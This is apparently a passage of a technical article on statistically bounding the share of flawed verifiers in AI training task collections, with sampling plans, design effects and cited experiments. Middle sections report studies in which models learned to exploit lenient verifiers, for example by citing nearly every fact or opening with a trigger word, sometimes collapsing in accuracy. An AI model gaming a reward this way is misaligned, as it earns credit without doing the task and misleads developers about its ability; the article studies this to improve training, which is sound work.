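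An equal split is simple but doesn't give the lowest bound. With 20 plants, allotting 4% of the risk to the sample and 1% to the plants lowers the bound from 1.47% to 1.34%. The auditor has to fix the split, like every other choice in the plan, before seeing any results.

OpenAI did something similar in 2024, but to select and train reviewers. Its engineers carefully labelled 50 tasks by hand, and every developer who wanted to join the screening had to pass a test based on them. OpenAI did not publish a detection rate for the screening itself, but reviewers who had passed the test still let through at least 82 tasks with material issues.

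### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

The calculation assumes that inspectors notice planted flaws as often as natural ones, but they may well notice planted ones more often. People plant the kinds of flaw they can think of, and inspectors look for the same kinds. Planting a flaw can also leave traces, such as a test that does not match the style of the tests around it. Natural flaws have already passed the checks of the collection's builders, and any later filter has removed the obvious ones.

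Zhang, Bai and colleagues deleted one of the verifier's tests in each of 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then checked whether their small set of trial solutions for the task would reveal the deletion. The sets revealed all 140 deletions, which on its own would imply a detection probability of at least 98%. But each set contained only one correct solution, the reference patch, so it could never expose a test that rejects other correct fixes. OpenAI's engineers found that problem more often than any other in the same benchmark. Zhang, Bai and colleagues caution that such checks cover only the solutions they constructed, and that real attempts by agents may be harder to judge.

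The cattle survey had the same problem. In experiments, the blood test for lumpy skin disease detected 83% of infections, but a preliminary field study in Bulgaria found only 59%, and later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia found 75–80%. The planners assumed 80%. If the true figure were 59%, their 106 negative herds would give 89% confidence instead of 95%. A task auditor's error could be larger. If inspectors find all 20 planted flaws but only half of the natural ones, the flaw rate after 300 clean tasks could be 2% instead of 1.5%.

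A team can narrow the gap by planting natural flaws from earlier audits. Zhang, Xu and colleagues released every SWE-Gym verdict with the evidence from running the code, and they suggest testing new verifiers on their 484 confirmed cases of wrongly accepted patches. Such cases are more realistic than artificial ones, but they still include only flaws that somebody found. If the inspector is a language model, it may also have seen the published tasks in training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact wording from some SWE-bench Verified tasks. A team that keeps the unrepaired versions of unpublished tasks has better material for planting.

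The estimate of s also depends on the mix of planted flaws, and it is too high if too many of them are easy to find. The best method of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found 93% of simple structural errors, such as links to missing pages, but only 84% of errors in content. A cautious auditor can measure s separately for each kind of flaw and use the lowest value, although this takes more planted flaws. Planting doesn't help with kinds of flaw that nobody has thought of.

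### False alarms

An inspector can also report a flaw in a sound task. These false alarms do not invalidate the bound, because they make a clean sample less likely at every flaw rate, but they do cause good collections to fail. If an inspector wrongly flags 1% of sound tasks, a flawless collection passes a zero-failure plan of 300 tasks only 4.9% of the time.

Disease surveys face the same problem. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* considers a test for tapeworm infection that wrongly flags 4% of healthy people. If 100 people are tested and at most one positive is allowed, a region with no infection has only an 8.7% chance of passing. With 7,500 people and up to 325 positives allowed, the chance rises to 93%. Such a plan relies on a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve*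 uses an older method by Cameron and Baldock that also assumes both error rates are known.

In a task audit, it is usually simpler to confirm each reported flaw before counting it, preferably by running a correct solution that the verifier rejects or a wrong one that it accepts. The full review in the SWE-Gym audit cleared nearly half of the tasks that went through it. OpenAI's screening in 2024 instead discarded a task if a single reviewer flagged it. That rule is reasonable for selecting tasks when losing some good ones is acceptable, but it would make almost any collection fail a zero-failure audit.

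A strict reviewer will sometimes dismiss a real flaw at the confirmation step. The relevant s is therefore the chance that a flaw is both found and confirmed, so the planted flaws have to go through confirmation as well.

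## Shared templates, mixed sources and unequal use in training

The bounds so far count every inspected task as separate evidence. But developers often make many tasks from one template, changing only details such as names and amounts. These tasks usually share a verifier, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them, and the auditor may learn almost nothing new by inspecting a second one.

### Tasks from one template pass or fail together

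Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested the verifiers of two collections of tasks in which AI agents operate software. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses the business platform ServiceNow. Abrich edited correct runs by hand so that they did something wrong, then checked whether the verifier rejected them. Some edits left out work or entered a wrong value, while others completed the task but also changed something the task hadn't asked for. An accepted run counted as a verifier error only if a separate check of the stored data confirmed the wrong effect.

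In one AppWorld template, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. A run that sends one request twice still passes, because the tests match requests to coworkers but don't count the requests. AppWorld has three tasks from this template, with different diners and amounts, and all three have this flaw. In another template, the agent can add the same song to a queue twice and still pass, also in all three tasks. These six tasks were the only ones with confirmed errors among 48 AppWorld tasks from 16 templates.

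Across both collections, 109 groups had the same edit applied to more than one task from a template, and in 107 of them every run got the same verdict. This figure exaggerates the similarity somewhat, because the verifiers rejected most edits and a group of rejections also counts as agreement. The six errors are stronger evidence because they filled exactly two groups of three tasks. If six flaws fell at random among 48 tasks in groups of three, this would happen about once in 100,000 times.

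WorkArena's flaw is in code that its form tasks share. A script on the page sets a flag when the agent fills in a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page and usually clears the flag. When the verifier ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 edited runs for which Abrich had a valid comparison.

Flaws also cluster by repository. In *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026), Prime Intellect reports checking whether the reference fix reliably passes in each of the 4,578 R2E-Gym tasks. It dropped 56, most of which had tests from aiohttp and tornado, networking libraries whose tests are sensitive to timing.

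### The design effect

Suppose an auditor draws 16 templates at random from a very large pool in which every template has the same number of tasks, inspects three tasks from each, and finds all 48 clean. If the 48 tasks were independent, the upper bound on the flaw rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/48), or about 6%. If each template's tasks are either all flawed or all sound, the auditor has only 16 independent results, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%. The example is modeled on the AppWorld audit, but Abrich did not choose templates at random and declines to estimate a flaw rate.

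Real templates may fall between these extremes. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike tasks from one template are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than tasks from different templates, and 1 if they always share the same status. When the auditor inspects m tasks from a template, each task contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of flawed ones, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρp(1 − p). The total is

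mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which measures how much clustering increases the variance compared with independent tasks. Dividing the number of inspected tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which replaces n in the bound.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect for three tasks per template | Effective size of 48 tasks | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
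| 0 | 1 | 48 | 6.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 32 | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 24 | 11.7% |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 14.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 16 | 17.1% |

Inspecting many tasks from few templates weakens the bound on the flaw rate. If flaws in tasks from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, 48 tasks from four templates count as only about seven independent tasks, and the bound rises to 33%.

The middle rows are approximate because the design effect describes a variance, while the bound depends on the probability of seeing no flaws. The standard inequality P(X ≥ 1) ≥ E[X]²/E[X²], where X is the number of flawed tasks among the m inspected, gives a conservative bound. For a correlation of 0.5, this raises the bound from 11.7% to 12.1%.

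An auditor cannot estimate ρ from a clean sample, because every task in it has the same status. The auditor has to either use an estimate from earlier audits or assume that ρ is 1 and count templates instead of tasks.

High correlations are common elsewhere in automatic scoring. *Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight attempts at the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, eight attempts count as 1.7 independent ones. The review also cites a finding that the votes of nine leading AI judges count as about two independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

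### Drawing individual tasks avoids the problem

Clustering does not weaken the bound for a simple random sample of individual tasks from the whole collection. If 300 tasks sampled this way from 10,000 are all clean, the upper bound is 97 flawed tasks, even if all 10,000 come from a few templates. The bound depends on how many possible samples avoid all D flawed tasks, which is the same wherever the flawed tasks are.

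By contrast, drawing 100 templates and inspecting three tasks from each also takes 300 inspections, but the bound can be as high as 2.95%. An auditor may still prefer to draw templates, because after reading the shared code once, the second and third tasks take less work to inspect. But if the tasks from a template are always all flawed or all clean, inspecting one task from each of the 100 templates gives the same bound with a third of the inspections.

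Templates also differ in size, which matters if each has the same chance of selection. Suppose one template produced 5,000 tasks and 500 others produced ten each. If only the large template's verifier is flawed, half the collection is flawed, but a random sample of 59 templates leaves out that template 88% of the time. Drawing individual tasks, or drawing templates in proportion to their size, prevents this.

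For a claim about future templates, the sample size is still the number of templates, not the number of tasks. Suppose 10,000 tasks come from 20 randomly chosen templates, and an auditor checks every task and finds no flaws. The collection is then free of flaws, but up to 13.9% of new templates from the same process could still be flawed.

### Collections from several sources

Developers also combine tasks from different generators or suppliers, and the quality can vary widely. Prime Intellect offers 23 task sets with about 365,000 tasks in total. It checks whether the reference fix earns the reward and, for some sets, whether an unchanged program also earns it. These basic checks removed 1.2% of R2E-Gym's tasks, 2.5% of SWE-Lego's, 15% of Scale-SWE's and 53% of Multi-SWE's.

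Suppose 9,000 tasks come from generator A and 1,000 from generator B. An auditor draws 150 from each, and all 300 are clean. The auditor would be wrong to put 300 into the formula and report a bound of 1%, because each task from A had a 1.7% chance of selection and each task from B had a 15% chance.

The bound has to cover every way of dividing the flawed tasks between A and B. The sample misses a flawed task with probability 1 − 150/9,000 = 98.3% if it is in A, but only 1 − 150/1,000 = 85% if it is in B. Moving a flaw from B to A makes a clean sample more likely, so the worst case has every flaw in A, the less densely sampled source. With 150 clean tasks sampled from A, the bound is 176 flawed tasks, or 1.8% of the whole collection.

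The rule of three gives nearly the same answer. The largest number of flawed tasks that the sample allows is about 3 divided by the lowest sampling fraction, here 3/(150/9,000) = 180. This shortcut works as long as the source with the lowest fraction contains at least that many tasks. If the auditor skips a source, all of its tasks could be flawed.

Taking equal samples from sources of very different sizes is therefore an inefficient way to bound the overall flaw rate. If an auditor inspected 100 tasks from each of Prime Intellect's 23 sets, or every task in the two sets with fewer than 100, about 2,240 clean tasks would bound the overall flaw rate at 0.68%. The same number drawn at random from all 365,000 tasks would bound it at 0.13%. The difference comes from the largest set, SWE-smith, which has 83,519 tasks but would supply only 100 of those inspected.

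Sampling both generators at the same rate, with 270 tasks from A and 30 from B, brings the overall bound back to 0.97%. But B could then have a flaw rate of more than 9%, which matters if B is the only source of tasks for some skill or if the developer later decides to use it more.

| Clean tasks from A | Clean tasks from B | Bound for the whole | Bound for A | Bound for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
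| 270 | 30 | 0.97% | 1.1% | 9.3% |
| 150 | 150 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 294 | 258 | 0.89% | 0.99% | 0.9% |

To rule out a flaw rate of 1% in each source separately, the auditor must inspect 294 tasks from A and 258 from B, or 552 in all. For the whole collection, 294 tasks drawn at random would be enough. B needs almost as many inspections as A because the required number depends only weakly on a source's size.

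All three bounds in a row hold simultaneously at 95% confidence if the auditor reports them only when both samples are clean. If any one of them is false, the chance that both samples are clean is at most 5%. An auditor who plans to accept A even if B fails is making two separate claims, and the chance that at least one is false can reach almost 10%. To limit the combined risk to 5%, the auditor can allow 2.5% for each source, which takes 360 tasks from A and 308 from B, or 668 in total.

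### Flawed tasks and flawed reward

A model in training may attempt some tasks far more often than others. The share of tasks that are flawed then differs from the share of attempts spent on them, and the second share is closer to what matters for the model. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tasks are flawed and the model attempts each of them five times as often as each of the others. The flaw rate is 1%, but 500 of every 10,400 attempts, or 4.8%, involve a flawed task.

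AppWorld's payment template shows how much the share of flawed tasks in training can depend on the developer. According to Abrich, three published training methods use 90 tasks that include the template's three, so they would give full reward for a duplicate payment request. Three other methods train only on AppWorld's easier tasks and never use the template. That flaw therefore affects 3.3% of the training tasks for the first three methods and none for the other three.

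To bound the share of flawed use, the auditor samples in proportion to planned use. One way is to list the training schedule with one line for every planned use of a task, draw n lines at random with replacement, and inspect the tasks on them. If a share q of the lines involves a flawed task, each draw hits one with probability q, so the bound is the familiar

q = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 299 clean draws, the auditor can rule out a share of 1%. If a task comes up twice, the auditor inspects it once but counts both draws. The draws do not bound the flaw rate of the collection, because rarely used tasks are unlikely to be selected.

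With two sources, the best way to divide the sample also depends on how training will use the tasks. If training will split its attempts equally between A and B, and use all tasks within each source equally often, 150 clean tasks from each source bound the share of training attempts that use flawed tasks at 0.99%. The same sample bounds the share of flawed tasks in the collection at only 1.8%.

How often training will use each task can be hard to predict because many training procedures choose tasks based on the model's progress. In that case, the auditor can do a short trial run and sample tasks from its log, but the result covers only that run. Longer training may use a different mix of tasks as the model starts to solve harder ones.

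### What flawed tasks did in the SWE-Gym runs

Counting how often a task is used also overstates its influence if the model learns nothing from it. The SWE-Gym experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt a task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the model gets no learning signal from that group.

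Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks, making a group of eight attempts each time a task came up. The audit had found tests that reject correct fixes in 142 of the tasks (28%). Before training, the model failed all eight attempts at 57 of these and sometimes solved the other 85. Over three training runs, the never-solved flawed tasks made up 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of the groups that gave a learning signal. The sometimes-solved flawed tasks made up 16.6% of the tasks and 19.5% of the groups that gave a signal.

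A flawed task can reward the wrong behavior. In one task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing, the hidden test also requires a second function that isn't in the issue. Of 40 training attempts, 30 did what was requested in the issue and got no reward. The only rewarded attempt did more than was requested.

However, the flaw does not distort the rewards in every group. For 20 of the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, the researchers could remove the suspect conditions from the tests and re-run the model's failed attempts. About 30% of those attempts then passed, and 26 of the 49 groups that had given a learning signal contained at least one of them. In the other 23, the suspect conditions had apparently made no difference to the rewards.

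Developers often drop tasks the model never solves. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the 77 never-solved tasks in the original set, both flawed and sound, with tasks the model sometimes solved. They also trained on 512 audited tasks matched to the original set in difficulty.

| Training set | Tasks known to reject correct fixes | Their share of groups with a learning signal | Average gain on two held-out benchmarks |
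|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 142 (28%) | 20.4% | 1.4 points |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 97 (19%) | 19.9% | 0.9 points |
| Audited | none | none | 3.9 points |

Replacing the never-solved tasks lowered the flaw rate by a third but left the share of the learning signal from flawed tasks almost unchanged. An audit that counts tasks would show a clear improvement, even though the flaws influenced training nearly as much as before. The lower gain in the second row is only weak evidence that the replacement did harm, because it depends on one poor run out of three.

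Models trained on the audited set scored 2.4 points higher than those trained on the original set on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. The results of individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but when each run's gains are averaged over both, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. The benefit may not come entirely from removing wrong rewards, because the audited set also replaced impossible tasks with hard ones that the model could learn to solve. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

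The researchers then added tests to catch wrong patches that had passed. The new tests covered 143 of the 512 audited tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrongly accepted patches in a sample. Scores changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than a model trained without them.

This result does not show that accepting wrong work is harmless. Three-quarters of the errors remained, and the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so they could not be used to tell whether the model now wrote fewer such patches. A concurrent project, Arctic-SWE, reports a gain from stronger tests on 4,889 tasks, but the result comes from single runs.

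### Leaky and optimistic verifiers

Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026) is a more direct test of verifiers that accept wrong work. Zhang trained small models on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection. One version of the training rewarded any program that passed the original tests, about three per exercise. The other used about 105 extra tests per exercise instead. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and the analysis method before collecting the data.

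Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per exercise from the model and counted an exercise as leaky if any solution passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. There were 77 leaky exercises. During training on the original tests, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts at leaky exercises failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% at the others. Yet after 400 training steps, the model trained on the extra tests was only 0.20 points better on held-out tasks than the one trained on the original tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The wrong programs that earned rewards did not become more common during training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake.

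Some of the extra tests were defective, so a program could fail them without being wrong. Zhang therefore reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them and judged 47.6% to be wrong (95% interval 36.4–60.5%), a result that the paper labels exploratory. The interval would be about 46–49% if the programs were independent, but it is wider because many of them are attempts at the same exercises. Comparing the two widths gives a design effect of roughly 43, so the 2,821 programs provide about as much information as 66 independent ones.

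The preliminary check also shows that a small clean sample is weak evidence. Across the study's three models, three exercises showed no leak before training, but more than half of their rewarded attempts during training failed the extra tests. The untrained models had passed the original tests at most four times on any of these exercises. Zhang notes that finding no wrong program among four is compatible with a true rate as high as 60%, using a two-sided interval; the one-sided bound is 53%.

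*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) found much more harm from a different kind of error. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked an action. A program could calculate exactly which facts mattered to each decision, so the researchers knew the true score of every explanation, whichever verifier set the reward.

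One faulty verifier checked only whether the facts the model cited were enough to justify the decision. A model can satisfy it by citing nearly everything. In one run, the faulty verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained with an exact verifier reached 0.838 and 0.905.

The researchers call a verifier optimistic if it scores explanations too high on average and pessimistic if it scores them too low. Optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones with the same tendency to rank worse explanations above better ones. In a second set of runs with different software, the ratio was 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. Compared with exact rewards, the verifier that explanations could satisfy by citing everything lowered the true score by 0.218 points on average in the original runs and by between 0.017 and 0.096 points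 in the replications.

In each of these runs, a single faulty verifier scored every task, so the flaw rate by this audit's definition was about 100%. The damage still ranged from serious to none. A verifier that lacked one of the system's access rules gave many wrong scores but mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and models trained with it did about as well as those trained with the exact verifier.

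Controlled experiments on arithmetic show the same range of outcomes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and continued to do mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off early. When the word was "python", the model wrote code-like text with an arbitrary answer, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The initial rate of wrong acceptances did not predict the outcome, and collapse could follow even when that rate was very low.

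A model may also fail to learn an exploit that a task allows. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training Qwen 3 models on about 750 coding problems with deliberately exploitable verifiers. The models learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

### What this implies for the tolerable flaw rate

For errors that the model cannot learn to trigger, a tolerable flaw rate of about 1% appears strict enough. Removing flawed tasks that made up 28% of the SWE-Gym training set raised performance by about two and a half points. If the damage is proportional to the flaw rate, which nobody has tested, a 1% rate would lower performance by about a tenth of a point, far less than the variation between training runs. Lowering the bound from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many inspections and would probably not measurably improve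 training.

Experiments with much higher flaw rates support some tolerance for flaws but show that it depends heavily on the model. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that reversed the reward on 40% of mathematics questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a benchmark, compared with 75.9% without reversals, but a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Abrich also cites an anonymous experiment in which making half of the training verifiers too permissive lowered true capability by 7 points.

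These studies do not support any particular tolerable rate for errors that the model can find and repeat. The experiments that ended in collapse used the same faulty verifier for every task, so they do not show what happens when 1% of tasks have an exploitable verifier and the rest are sound.

Shared code makes these flaws more dangerous because the same trick earns a reward on many tasks, but it also makes them easier to sample. If a flaw affects 2% of the tasks in a large collection, a random sample of 300 has a 99.8% chance of including at least one affected task. The auditor still has to recognise the flaw, so in an audit for exploitable errors, inspecting each task more closely may help more than taking a larger sample.

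The tolerable flaw rate should also apply to the tasks' planned use in training rather than to the number of tasks. Dropping tasks that the model never solves can bring a collection under the limit without removing the flaws that influence training. Limiting the share of planned use that is flawed avoids part of this problem. Sampling from the groups that gave a learning signal in a trial run gets even closer to what the model learns from.

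## Choosing a plan and what to do when a flaw turns up

Several plans can rule out the same tolerable flaw rate with the same confidence. They differ in how often they reject a collection that is better than required. Zero-failure plans often reject such collections, so the auditor also has to decide in advance what to do if a flaw turns up.

### The operating characteristic curve

A plan's operating characteristic curve gives the probability that it accepts a collection at each possible true flaw rate p. For a zero-failure plan and a very large collection, the curve is (1 − p)^n. With the n = 299 tasks needed to rule out a flaw rate of 1%, the plan accepts a collection 97% of the time if the true rate is 0.01%, 74% at 0.1%, 22% at 0.5% and 5% at 1%.

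A collection with a flaw rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the tolerable rate, still fails about one audit in four. To pass 95% of the time, a collection needs a flaw rate of about 0.017%, or 1/58 of the tolerable rate.

Quality engineers call the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. At a true flaw rate of 0.1%, the producer's risk here is 26%. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* uses α for the producer's risk and β for the consumer's, but the α in the bounds for a clean sample is the consumer's risk. An auditor who copies "α = 0.05" from an industrial table may therefore be limiting the wrong error.

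### Allowing one or two flaws

If the acceptance number c is 1, the auditor accepts the collection when the sample contains no flawed task or exactly one. The probability of acceptance is then

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1)

If 1% of tasks are flawed, a sample of 473 has a 0.86% chance of containing no flawed tasks and a 4.12% chance of containing exactly one, for a total of just under 5%. Allowing two flaws adds the chance of finding exactly two, so keeping the total under 5% requires 628 tasks.

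| True flaw rate | 299 tasks, none flawed | 473 tasks, at most one flawed | 628 tasks, at most two flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.24% | 0.08% | 0.03% |

All three plans rule out a 1% flaw rate at 95% confidence, but the larger ones are much better at telling good collections from bad. SQC Online's *About Accept-On-Zero (AOZ) Plans* notes that a zero-failure plan's acceptance curve falls fastest at the lowest flaw rates. One flawed task in the sample causes rejection, so the first few flaws in a collection noticeably lower its chance of acceptance. A plan that allows one flaw rejects only when the sample contains at least two, so its curve starts out almost flat.

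An auditor can also choose a plan by fixing two points on the curve. Suppose the plan should accept at least 95% of the time when the flaw rate is 0.1% and at most 5% of the time when it is 1%. No direct formula gives n and c, but a short search shows that the smallest single-sample plan that meets both conditions samples 628 tasks and allows two flaws.

### The case for and against zero

H. F. Dodge and H. G. Romig worked out much of this theory for the Bell telephone system. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they set out to protect the buyer with as little inspection as possible. They counted all the inspection that a plan causes, including the inspection of every remaining item in a batch that fails.

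A zero-failure plan needs a smaller sample than a plan that allows some defects, but it can require more inspection overall. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, give an example with batches of 1,000 items, a tolerable defect rate of 3%, a consumer's risk of 10% and a usual factory defect rate of 0.45%. Rejected batches are inspected in full. The zero-failure plan has a sample of 75 and accepts 71% of batches, so an average of 340 items per batch are inspected. A plan with a sample of 170 and two defects allowed accepts 96% of batches, and the average is 205.

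The same happens with tasks. If a collection of 10,000 tasks has ten flawed ones and a failed audit means inspecting every task, the three plans in the table need about 2,800, 1,200 and 830 inspections on average.

Zero-failure plans became popular anyway. Nicholas Squeglia developed a widely used set as an alternative to MIL-STD-105E, the US military's sampling tables. According to the publisher of *Zero Acceptance Number Sampling Plans, Sixth Edition* (Squeglia, 2023), his plans aim to protect the buyer at least as well with less inspection, and aerospace and medical device companies still use them. The US Department of Defense issued its own zero-failure plans in 1996 as MIL-STD-1916. SQC Online attributes part of the popularity of zero-failure plans to companies that fear lawsuits and want no record of knowingly passing a batch with a defect in the sample.

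The zero-failure rule is simple to apply and needs the smallest sample for a given tolerable rate. If "flaw" is clearly defined, the rule also prevents arguments about whether a flaw is serious enough to matter. Levinson, in the trade magazine *Quality Digest*, considers the rule viable when a supplier is extremely confident in its quality. In Levinson's example, a zero-failure plan with a sample of 15 accepts a batch with 4% defects only 54% of the time, whereas the traditional tables are designed to accept about 95% of batches at the defect rate defined as acceptable.

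Requiring zero failures does not alone protect the buyer. Chirico's *The Paradox of Acceptance Sampling* (2018) criticizes an aerospace standard that adopted zero-failure plans to reduce the consumer's risk, because most of its plans protect the buyer less well than the older military tables do at the defect rates those tables were designed to catch. A sample of 20 clean tasks passes a zero-failure rule but still allows a flaw rate of 13.9%.

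The choice depends mostly on how much a rejection costs. At a true flaw rate of 0.1%, allowing one flaw instead of none takes 174 more inspections and lowers the chance of rejection by 18 percentage points. The extra inspections are worthwhile if a rejection costs at least as much as about 1,000 inspections. Discarding a good collection or inspecting all of it may well cost that much, but searching for the cause and auditing again may not. *Comparing the cost of quality between C = 0 acceptance plans* also includes the costs to both producer and consumer, and finds that each kind of plan is better in some circumstances.

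### What one flaw does to the bound

If an auditor inspects all n tasks and finds one flawed, the upper bound is the flaw rate at which a sample with at most one flaw would turn up 5% of the time. For a large sample and a small p, with λ = np as the expected number of flawed tasks in the sample, the equation is approximately

e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05

After one flaw in n tasks, the 95% upper bound on the flaw rate is about 4.74/n. After two flaws, it is about 6.3/n. Scholz gives the exact bound after x flaws as the spreadsheet formula BETAINV(0.95, x + 1, n − x). For 300 tasks, the exact bound is 0.99% with no flaws, 1.57% with one and 2.08% with two.

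One flaw in a sample of 300 does not show that the collection's flaw rate is above the tolerable 1%. The simplest estimate from that result is 0.33%, and even at a true rate of 0.1%, about a quarter of samples of 300 would contain at least one flaw. Seven flaws would be needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is above 1%. With one to six flaws, the sample neither rules out a rate of 1% nor shows that the rate is higher. A zero-failure plan rejects the collection after any flaw because the sample has not shown that the rate is low enough.

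### Repairing the task and finding the cause

If an auditor finds one flawed task in a sample of 300, repairs it and reports a clean sample, the result is no evidence about the tasks outside the sample. Such repairs would make any sample clean, however many flaws the collection has.

Repairing a flawed task found in the sample barely lowers the upper bound on the number of flawed tasks. In a collection of 10,000 tasks, one flaw in a sample of 300 gives an exact upper bound of 155 flawed tasks, and repairing that task lowers the bound to 154. Anyone who then reported the sample as clean would be claiming a bound of 97.

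The flaw is more useful as a clue to where other flaws are. If it comes from a template or shared code, other tasks probably have it too, as with AppWorld's payment requests. The auditor can look for every task that uses the same code, and then for other verifiers that make the same kind of comparison. Dodge and Romig found that the cost of inspecting failed batches led factories to look for the source of defects, and wrote that removing the causes controls quality more efficiently than inspection does.

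After such a search has removed one kind of flaw everywhere, and if the other 299 tasks in the old sample showed no flaw of any other kind, the team can claim the original bound of 1% only if the auditor had decided before the audit to handle that kind by a complete search. Otherwise the auditor could exclude any flaw that turned up by calling it a separate kind. The safe course is to draw a new random sample from the whole repaired collection. Inspecting the old sample again would give no new evidence, because its tasks are already known to be sound.

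### Auditing again after a failure

A new sample has its own problem, because each audit is another chance to accept a bad collection. Suppose the true flaw rate is 1% and the repairs between audits barely change it. Each sample of 299 is clean 4.95% of the time, so the chance that at least one of five fresh samples is clean is

1 − (1 − 0.0495)^5 = 0.224

The chance of accepting the collection has risen from 5% to about 22%, even though the auditor drew every sample correctly. Readers can't tell this from a report that mentions only the last audit.

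Drug makers face the same temptation when a batch fails a laboratory test. In *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), the FDA objects to repeating a test until it passes, which regulators call "testing into compliance." It expects laboratories to set the number of retests beforehand.

A task auditor can similarly set a maximum number of attempts and divide α among them. If each of five attempts has at most a 1% chance of accepting a collection with a flaw rate of 1% or more, the total chance of accepting such a collection is at most 5%, even if the repairs fix nothing.

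| Attempts allowed | Risk per attempt | Clean tasks needed in an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 368 |
| 3 | 1.67% | 408 |
| 5 | 1% | 459 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 528 |

A larger sample requires few extra inspections relative to the number of attempts it allows, but it is also more likely to include a flaw. At a true flaw rate of 0.1%, a sample of 459 tasks has a 63% chance of being clean, compared with 74% for a sample of 299.

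A team that doesn't know how many audits it will need can halve the risk each time, using 2.5% for the first audit, 1.25% for the second and so on. The total risk then never exceeds 5%. The first three audits need 368, 437 and 505 tasks, and each later audit needs about 69 more than the one before.

### Stopping early and carrying on

In a zero-failure plan, the first confirmed flaw settles the outcome, so the auditor can stop there without changing the operating characteristic curve. The average number of inspections is then

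(1 − (1 − p)^n) / p

Under the 299-task plan, an auditor who stops at the first flaw checks an average of 259 tasks if the flaw rate is 0.1% and 95 if it is 1%. At the 55% rate that Zhang, Xu and colleagues found in SWE-Gym, the average is below two, so an auditor can reject a very bad collection with very little work.

Stopping at the first flaw leaves the auditor with less information about the flaw rate, but the clean tasks before it still give a valid bound by the usual formula if the auditor committed in advance to stopping there. For example, if the first flaw is in the 120th task, the 119 clean tasks before it give a bound of 2.5%. Finishing the sample gives a better estimate and may reveal other causes of flaws, which can be worth the extra work if the team plans to repair the collection.

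Extending a sample after it fails raises the chance of accepting a collection with too many flaws. Suppose the auditor finds one flaw in 299 tasks, then inspects 174 more because a plan with 473 tasks would have allowed one flaw. If those 174 are clean, the sample looks like a pass under the larger plan. But the collection has had two ways to pass, so at a true flaw rate of 1% the chance of acceptance is 7.6% instead of 5%. If the auditor is also willing to continue to 628 tasks and allow two flaws, the chance rises to 9.3%.

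A second sample is legitimate if the plan includes it from the start. Under ISO (2011), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, inspectors accept a batch if the first sample has no defective items, reject it if there are two or more, and draw a second sample only if there is exactly one. For a tolerable flaw rate of 1%, an auditor could inspect 350 tasks and, after exactly one flaw, another 164 that must all be clean. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of accepting after the first sample is 3.0% and the chance of accepting after the second is 2.0%, for a total of 5%. If the true rate is 0.1%, this plan leads to acceptance 91% of the time and requires about 390 inspections on average. The single sample of 473, which allows one flaw, leads to acceptance 92% of the time. Dodge and Romig found that such double sampling usually reduced inspection by more than 10%, and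 sometimes by half, but that interrupting the work to draw a second sample could cancel the saving.

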